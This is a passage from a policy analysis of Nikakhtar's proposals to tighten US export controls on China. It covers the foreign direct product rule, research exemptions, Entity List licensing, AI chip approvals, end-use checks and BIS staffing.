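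Nikakhtar's worry about losing research money rested on her claim that legacy chips bring in about 95% of the industry's manufacturing revenue. She cited no source for the figure, which predates most of the AI boom. Ball had a better reason to worry about legacy chips. Shortages of them held up car production during the pandemic, and a country that made most of the world's supply could cause such shortages on purpose, as China has done with rare earths.

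### Foreign-made goods and parts inside other products

Some of Nikakhtar's proposals would have extended American law to more goods made abroad. She wanted a lower de minimis threshold for sensitive items going to China. If a German company builds a $10 million machine containing $2 million of controlled American parts, the American share is 20%. That is below the 25% threshold for China, so the de minimis rule does not bring the sale under US control. The threshold for Iran is 10%, so the same machine would need an American licence to go there, unless an exception applied.

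She did not say what the threshold for China should be. If it were 10%, the German company would need a licence unless it replaced half of its American parts with European or Japanese ones. That would bring the American share down to exactly 10%, which is within the limit. American suppliers would then lose those sales, and China would still get the machine.

The foreign direct product rule is harder to avoid in this way because it depends on how a company makes a product rather than what the product contains. In its general form, the rule applies to an item if a company made it with certain controlled American technology or software, it would face certain controls in the United States, and it is going to a listed country, such as China. Nikakhtar thought the lists of qualifying technologies and products were too short. She wanted the rule to cover any product made with American technology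 controlled for a broad range of reasons, if the product would be controlled for any reason in the United States.

BIS has instead extended the rule to particular products. In December 2024 it wrote new versions for chipmaking equipment and some chips, but exempted countries whose policies matched its own. McGuire wanted to suspend the exemptions for key allies until their controls fully matched American ones. Ball preferred to try diplomacy first and use the rule if diplomacy did not work soon. Nikakhtar's version would affect many more allied companies, including some whose governments already cooperate.

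Her "see-through" proposal would keep a controlled part under the EAR even after a manufacturer builds it into another product, if that product is going to China or another country of concern. The State Department's arms export rules already treat weapons parts this way. She gave the example of a gaming computer that contains highly sensitive chips. If the computer itself is not on the Commerce Control List, and neither the buyer nor the use is prohibited, it can go to China without a licence, and China can send it on to Russia.

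The gap was narrower than her example suggests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says that the October 2022 rules already covered computers as well as advanced chips, so putting a restricted AI chip in a computer did not exempt it. The November 2026 rule goes further for data centres serving Chinese companies. It has no de minimis threshold, and it still covers American AI chips after a foreign manufacturer has built them into its own product.

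A see-through rule for every controlled part would be much harder to run. Weapons have few buyers, but exporters of cars, phones and medical scanners would have to trace thousands of parts from many suppliers. The AI chip rules suggest it would be more practical to trace only the most important parts.

Nikakhtar also wanted to remove the "specially designed" test, which limits some controls to items designed for a controlled purpose. She argued that the designer's intention should not matter if a part can perform at the controlled level.

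### Research, publication and data

The EAR do not cover "fundamental research", meaning science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and have not agreed to restrict. A Chinese student can therefore work on advanced chips or AI in an American laboratory without a licence if the team intends to publish. Nikakhtar objected that possible later publication was no reason to share the work today. She feared that China's government would recruit students through its talent programmes or pressure them to bring technology home.

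In 2022 Nikakhtar wanted universities to need licences before sharing controlled technology with any "non-U.S. persons", and suggested that the government send them notices while it changed the rules. In 2023 she limited the proposal to countries of concern and to research involving technologies on the Commerce Control List. The later version is easier to defend because universities would not need a licence to share technology with, for example, a Canadian researcher.

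She also wanted stricter rules on "deemed exports", which treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Under the EAR, only the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts, while the arms rules count every citizenship the person has held. The EAR also define the "use" of a technology as all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. A company that teaches a foreign engineer only five of these has not passed on "use" technology and may not need a licence.

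Universities have long defended the exemption for fundamental research. In 1985, President Reagan signed a directive that made it national policy to leave such research unrestricted as far as possible and to classify work too dangerous to share. American laboratories depend heavily on foreign graduate students, and Nikakhtar did not weigh how licensing would slow their hiring and make it harder for colleagues to talk freely.

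Nikakhtar also wanted anyone publishing the highest-risk technologies to get a licence first. Published technology and software are generally outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and she said a company could escape the controls by putting its most sensitive technology online, even temporarily. Few companies would give their secrets to every competitor just to avoid a licence, but the exemption matters for AI because some developers publish their model weights, which even the January 2025 rule did not control.

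A publication licence would face serious First Amendment problems, because American courts are very reluctant to let the government require permission before someone publishes. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code, and held that the EAR's licensing rules for such code were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding, but it shows what the government would have to overcome. Nikakhtar also could not limit the burden to a few countries, since anything published openly reaches China and everyone else at once.

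Her proposal on data has come closest to becoming law. In 2022 she asked for export controls on sensitive data, which she said China was using to build dangerous AI and surveillance systems. She also wanted to stop American companies from putting data storage centres in adversary countries. The Justice Department, rather than BIS, issued a rule that took effect in April 2025. It bars Americans from selling large sets of sensitive personal data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or to people and companies tied to them. The rule covers health, financial, genetic, biometric and location data, among other kinds, with thresholds such as more than 100 people for human genomic data and more than 10,000 for health records. Companies that meet security requirements may still sign some employment, investment and supplier contracts that would give access to the data. The rule is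 narrower than what she asked for because, apart from certain government-related data, it covers only information about people, and not the industrial and technical data that a company might also want to keep from China.

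## Which Chinese buyers should get licences, and who should decide

Nikakhtar wanted BIS to apply a presumption of denial to licences for exports to any buyer on the Entity List, and for exports of sensitive technology to any buyer in China. In May 2023 she admitted that the second proposal was "very drastic" but said there was no other way to stop China from misusing the technology.

### Presumption of denial

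By her count, the Entity List then had about 2,404 names, including 586 in China. She wanted BIS to add every company that supports the Chinese or Russian armed forces, even indirectly. She also thought BIS was too lenient with hundreds of organisations already listed. It reviewed licence applications for Huawei, SMIC and the genetics company BGI case by case. Applications for the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned group central to China's military aircraft industry, had a presumption of approval. She called it absurd that a military supplier should get better treatment because it was listed.

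Being listed probably did not leave AVIC better off. Even EAR99 sales to a listed company generally need a licence, so they face an added review even under a presumption of approval. The BIS guidance she quoted also describes the Entity List's rules as "supplemental" to other controls, which suggests that a listing does not relax the review of a sensitive item.

Huawei's treatment was also more mixed than she said. In a December 2023 report critical of BIS, the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee found that BIS still presumed denial for items that could support 5G. For SMIC, the presumption originally covered only items needed specifically for chips at 10 nanometres or below.

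The committee had stronger evidence that listed companies could still get American technology. From November 2020 to April 2021, BIS approved licences worth $60 billion for Huawei and $40 billion for SMIC. In the first three months of 2022, it denied only 8% of applications to supply listed Chinese companies. Actual sales may have been much smaller, because licence holders don't have to make the sales.

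A stricter label might not change such licensing decisions, since neither ECRA nor the EAR defines "presumption of denial". Committee staff heard about an application to supply a company listed for its part in the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Commerce and Defense argued for approval because the export was unrelated to the reason for the listing, and the licence was granted despite the State Department's concerns. The committee wanted "presumption of denial" to mean refusal in almost every case.

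It also recommended a "policy of denial" for all China-bound items that the United States controls for national security reasons, citing Nikakhtar and Coonen in support. The EAR then had a general policy of approving such items for civilian buyers. The US-China Commission has since asked Congress for a similar change, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

Kevin Wolf, who testified beside Nikakhtar in May 2023, has long argued that export controls work best when allies adopt the same ones. Otherwise, under a policy of denial, a foreign company may get permission to sell what BIS has refused. The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on dual-use controls, share a list of items but make their own licensing decisions. They must agree unanimously to add to the list. Russia is a member, and Wolf guessed that it had vetoed every significant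 change in December 2022. The House committee wanted smaller groups of allies to agree on common rules instead.

### Licences for AI chips

For some AI chips, the government has moved away from Nikakhtar's position. MeriTalk reported that President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China on the condition that 25% of the profits go to the United States. In January 2026, BIS followed with a rule that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applicants that meet additional security requirements.

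By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Tencent could receive 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences, as Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes. Nvidia said it had made only "limited shipments", and by November it had stopped them.

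Under Nikakhtar's policy, BIS would probably have refused nearly all of these licences. Several witnesses at a House hearing soon after Trump's decision would have agreed with her. Jon Finer, a former deputy national security adviser, said that China could make only 1% to 3% as much computing power as the United States and its partners, and he saw no good reason to help it fill the gap. His argument is simpler than hers because it applies even if every buyer is a genuine civilian. Case-by-case review lets officials limit the number of chips, as they did here, but it can't guarantee what Chinese companies will use them for.

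On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions. Nine days later Kevin Hassett, the President's chief economic adviser, said the government would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, and he promised stricter procedures for sales of the next generation (Bloomberg, *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says*, 2026). The statements are compatible because Bessent was talking about older chips. Congress may go further. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that Michael McCaul, who chaired the House committee when it reported on BIS, expected bipartisan support for a law on chip exports.

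Between the two statements, BIS added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and six other organisations to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. BIS did not have to prove any diversion had occurred, and this low threshold is one reason Nikakhtar wanted to use the list more. Shilov (2026) pointed out in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* that the listing may still leave a way to obtain lower-performance chips.

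### Subsidiaries, affiliates and Honor

BIS has usually listed individual companies rather than whole corporate groups. SenseTime, a Chinese maker of AI surveillance systems, told investors that its listing had not materially harmed its business. Its lawyer had concluded that the restrictions applied only to its Beijing company, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee reported.

Nikakhtar proposed borrowing a test from American trade law. Trade officials treat a foreign government's 25% stake in a company as control and a 5% stake as affiliation. They also look for ties such as shared directors or managers, family relationships, or heavy dependence on one customer. She wanted BIS to apply the same percentages to listed companies and name as many of their affiliates as it could. Companies with the less formal ties would come under the restrictions automatically, and exporters would have to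 identify them. The test would apply only in countries of concern.

Suppose a listed company owns 30% of a subsidiary that BIS has not listed, and no other listed company owns a share. Under Nikakhtar's test, the subsidiary would count as controlled by its parent and be restricted too. The rule BIS published in September 2025 would not restrict it, because that rule covers only companies in which listed ones hold at least 50%. If the parent's stake were 6%, the subsidiary would still count as affiliated under her test, even if the parent were only a passive investor. A threshold as low as 5% could therefore restrict many companies that a listed shareholder has no power to direct. The 50% threshold is easier to avoid, because a parent can sell a few shares to get below it and still keep effective control.

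For now, the BIS rule does not apply even to wholly owned subsidiaries, because BIS has extended the suspension that began in November 2025 until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce. BIS can still list subsidiaries one at a time, and it named Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, separately. Its November 2026 rule on data centres uses the location of the headquarters of a customer's ultimate parent rather than ownership percentages, as Morrison Foerster explains.

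Nikakhtar's main example was Honor, a phone business that Huawei sold after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. She said Honor was helping Huawei obtain American goods, and she found it "astounding" that BIS had not listed Honor four years later. Honor was still not on the list when the House committee published its report. The committee wanted BIS to list entire corporate networks, or at least to adopt a 50% rule.

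Neither ownership percentage would necessarily have covered Honor, because Huawei had sold it. BIS would have had to show that Honor still had ties to Huawei, or it could simply have used its existing power to list a company that poses a significant risk. Honor is therefore better evidence that BIS was reluctant to act than that it lacked a legal test.

Nikakhtar also suggested that exporters unsure about a buyer's ties could ask it for a signed statement. This fits poorly with her view that Beijing compels its companies to get around American controls, because a company under that pressure could sign a false statement.

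### Naming military companies

In March 2021, Nikakhtar told the US-China Commission that the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which then had 44 names, was too short. The law appeared to require "substantial evidence" against each company, which she thought would slow the Pentagon down. She proposed using the Entity List's standard, "reasonable cause to believe". She also suggested that the Pentagon might list most companies in China's strategic industries without investigating each one, because Chinese law requires them to help the state.

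The case of Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, shows the risk of listing a company on weak evidence. A week before Nikakhtar testified, a federal court in Washington issued a preliminary injunction against the Pentagon's listing of Xiaomi because the evidence was insufficient. She mentioned the injunction only in footnotes, and the Pentagon dropped the listing two months later. At the time, Americans could not trade shares in companies on the Pentagon's list, so a mistake was expensive for the company and its investors. Her standard would have made the listing easier to defend in court without making the evidence any stronger.

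Companies find it much harder to challenge the Entity List, because Congress exempted it from the usual law on court review of agency decisions. The House committee knew of no Chinese company that had won such a case. The committee wanted BIS to use the Pentagon list's broader definition of a military company, but did not adopt Nikakhtar's evidence standard for that list. BIS's own list of military end users had only 71 Chinese names.

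In 2022, Nikakhtar asked Congress to give every agency the same test for ties to the Chinese state. BIS approved AI chip sales to companies that the Pentagon associates with the Chinese military, which supports her complaint that agencies are inconsistent. But a common test would not settle how being on the Pentagon's list should affect a company's access to exports, because the list does not itself ban them.

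### What the licensing figures show

Nikakhtar thought BIS's low denial rate was a sign of weak controls. The table gives her figures for 2017 to 2021, with the last column calculated from them.

| Year | Applications | Approved | Returned without action | Denied | Denied, % of all | Denied, % of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 34,142 | 28,891 | 4,949 | 302 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2018 | 35,346 | 30,379 | 4,686 | 281 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
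| 2019 | 34,207 | 29,327 | 4,561 | 319 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2020 | 37,895 | 32,687 | 4,754 | 454 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 2021 | 41,446 | 35,630 | 5,109 | 707 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

In 2021 BIS denied 1.7% of all applications, and 1.9% of the 36,337 it decided. Both figures cover exports to all countries, not just China. Nikakhtar argued that exports to allies often qualify for exceptions, so the remaining applications should be the most sensitive. But the largest group of approvals was for military aircraft and related items, which the United States does not license for China because of its arms embargo. The denial rate can also be low because companies don't apply when they expect a refusal.

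She also said, without giving a source, that BIS approves "well over 90%" of licences for China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee found that BIS approved nearly 90% of applications to send items on the Commerce Control List to China in 2021. For technology controlled for national security reasons, the approval rate was above 95% as of August 2021. Her figure therefore fits some of the most sensitive exports but is too high for the list as a whole. She may have left out returned applications, which would raise the worldwide approval rate for 2021 from 86% to 98%.

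Nikakhtar said licensing officers sometimes returned an application to avoid a dispute between agencies. Some exporters then gave up the sale, while others went ahead because nobody had refused them a licence. She wanted BIS to explain why it returns applications and to publish its figures by country, product and type of buyer. She also wanted Congress to get confidential data from the electronic system in which exporters record their shipments. She warned that the recorded values can be far too low, for example when a company prices controlled software at $1 and assigns the rest of the value to the computer it comes with.

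This is one of her strongest proposals, because Congress couldn't answer its questions from the worldwide totals. In November 2020 McCaul requested data on licensing decisions for listed Chinese companies. BIS sent partial data six months later, covering only Huawei and SMIC, and sent more in January 2023. His committee recommended that the law require regular reports. In August 2025 President Trump signed an act that requires BIS to report to Congress every year on licence applications for listed companies in China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

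Brian Mast, McCaul's successor, used his powers under ECRA to release the AI chip approvals to the public, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals included the buyers' names and the number of chips, so readers could compare the names with the Pentagon's list.

### End-use checks

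A licence usually comes with conditions, such as a ban on passing the goods to another company. BIS sends officials to check compliance, but in China they need the government's permission. Nikakhtar told senators in 2022 that permission can take weeks, which gives a company time to alter its records. In 2023 she added that the visits last only a few hours. China's commerce ministry allows other US Commerce Department officials to carry out much fuller audits in trade cases, and she suspected the ministry was hiding export violations.

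The House Foreign Affairs Committee gave figures that support her concern. American officials made an average of 55 checks a year in China between 2016 and 2021, equal to roughly 1.4% of the about 4,000 licences active at the time. Under a classified agreement from 2004, they must request a check within 180 days of shipment, while in other countries they may have up to five years. More than 100 days can pass between a request and a visit.

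Nikakhtar wanted BIS to stop licensing sensitive exports to China until BIS officials could make full checks as often as they liked. In 2022 she had proposed a presumption of denial as the minimum. The committee was less strict, and asked Commerce either to renegotiate the agreement or to restrict exports further. Her proposal would give Beijing a reason to cooperate only if Chinese companies wanted the goods badly enough.

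Even with full access, an inspector could confirm that a machine is still in the factory or count the chips in a data centre, but couldn't easily tell what someone used those chips to compute last month. Nikakhtar also wanted better audit training for the inspectors and public reports on their visits, with business secrets removed.

### Who gets a vote

Nikakhtar told the House subcommittee that BIS's Assistant Secretary for Export Administration could override the votes of other agencies. She was right that BIS had more power than an equal vote would give it, but she misidentified the stage at which it had that power.

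Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, sets out what happens when Commerce, Defense, State and Energy disagree about a licence. The case first goes to an Operating Committee, where the chair, a BIS career official, decides after hearing the agencies' views. The committee decides cases involving certain jet engine technology and commercial satellites by majority vote instead. An agency that objects has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which the Assistant Secretary chairs but which decides by majority vote. Further appeals go to a cabinet-level board, which also decides by majority, and then to the President. BIS can therefore overrule the other agencies only at the first stage, and only if none of them appeals.

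In the 2019 fiscal year, BIS handled more than 34,000 applications, and only 380 cases reached the Operating Committee. Its chair decided 179 without agreement among the agencies, and 23 against the majority, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Giving the agencies equal votes would have changed few decisions directly, though the number might be higher if agencies had more than five days to prepare an appeal. The House committee recommended majority votes at the first stage.

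Nikakhtar went further and wanted the National Security Council, the President's security staff, to break ties. Coonen preferred to treat a tie as a denial, which would reliably produce more refusals. The results of Nikakhtar's rule would depend on what the President wanted. Trump himself decided to allow the H200 sales, but his administration has also used the council to tighten controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the council had written the bureau's November 2026 rule on remote access and directed the bureau to issue it.

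The agencies can already add a company to the Entity List by majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. Commerce still controls the agenda, because only its chair can call a vote. In 2021, McCaul asked for the memory-chip maker YMTC to be added to the list, and the government took nearly two years to do so. Nikakhtar wanted deadlines, nominations from the public and published reasons for any decision not to list a company.

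### Money and staff

Poor tools and too little expertise may be a simpler explanation for some of these delays. BIS analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel, according to a think-tank study that the House Foreign Affairs Committee cited. A former official told the committee's staff that only one BIS employee at the time was proficient in Mandarin. The committee accepted that BIS needed better technology and more specialists, and suggested charging fees for some licences, such as those for adversary countries. But it blamed the bureau's attitude more, and quoted Nikakhtar's view that BIS saw itself "more as an export promotion agency" than a security regulator.

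Several of her proposals would add to officials' work. Each new name on the Entity List brings more applications to review. BIS would also have to judge public nominations, publish inspection reports and trace corporate ownership. She conceded that it lacked the resources to find every affiliate, which is why she wanted exporters to do part of the job. Near-automatic refusal would save time on each application, but officials would still need to identify the real buyer.

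The US-China Commission has proposed a larger change, asking Congress to consider merging BIS with the Treasury's sanctions office and parts of the State and Defense Departments, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It also wanted an intelligence unit inside BIS and rewards for people who report violations. A merger could take licensing away from the Commerce Department, which also promotes exports, but the new agency would still need analysts who can read Chinese company records.
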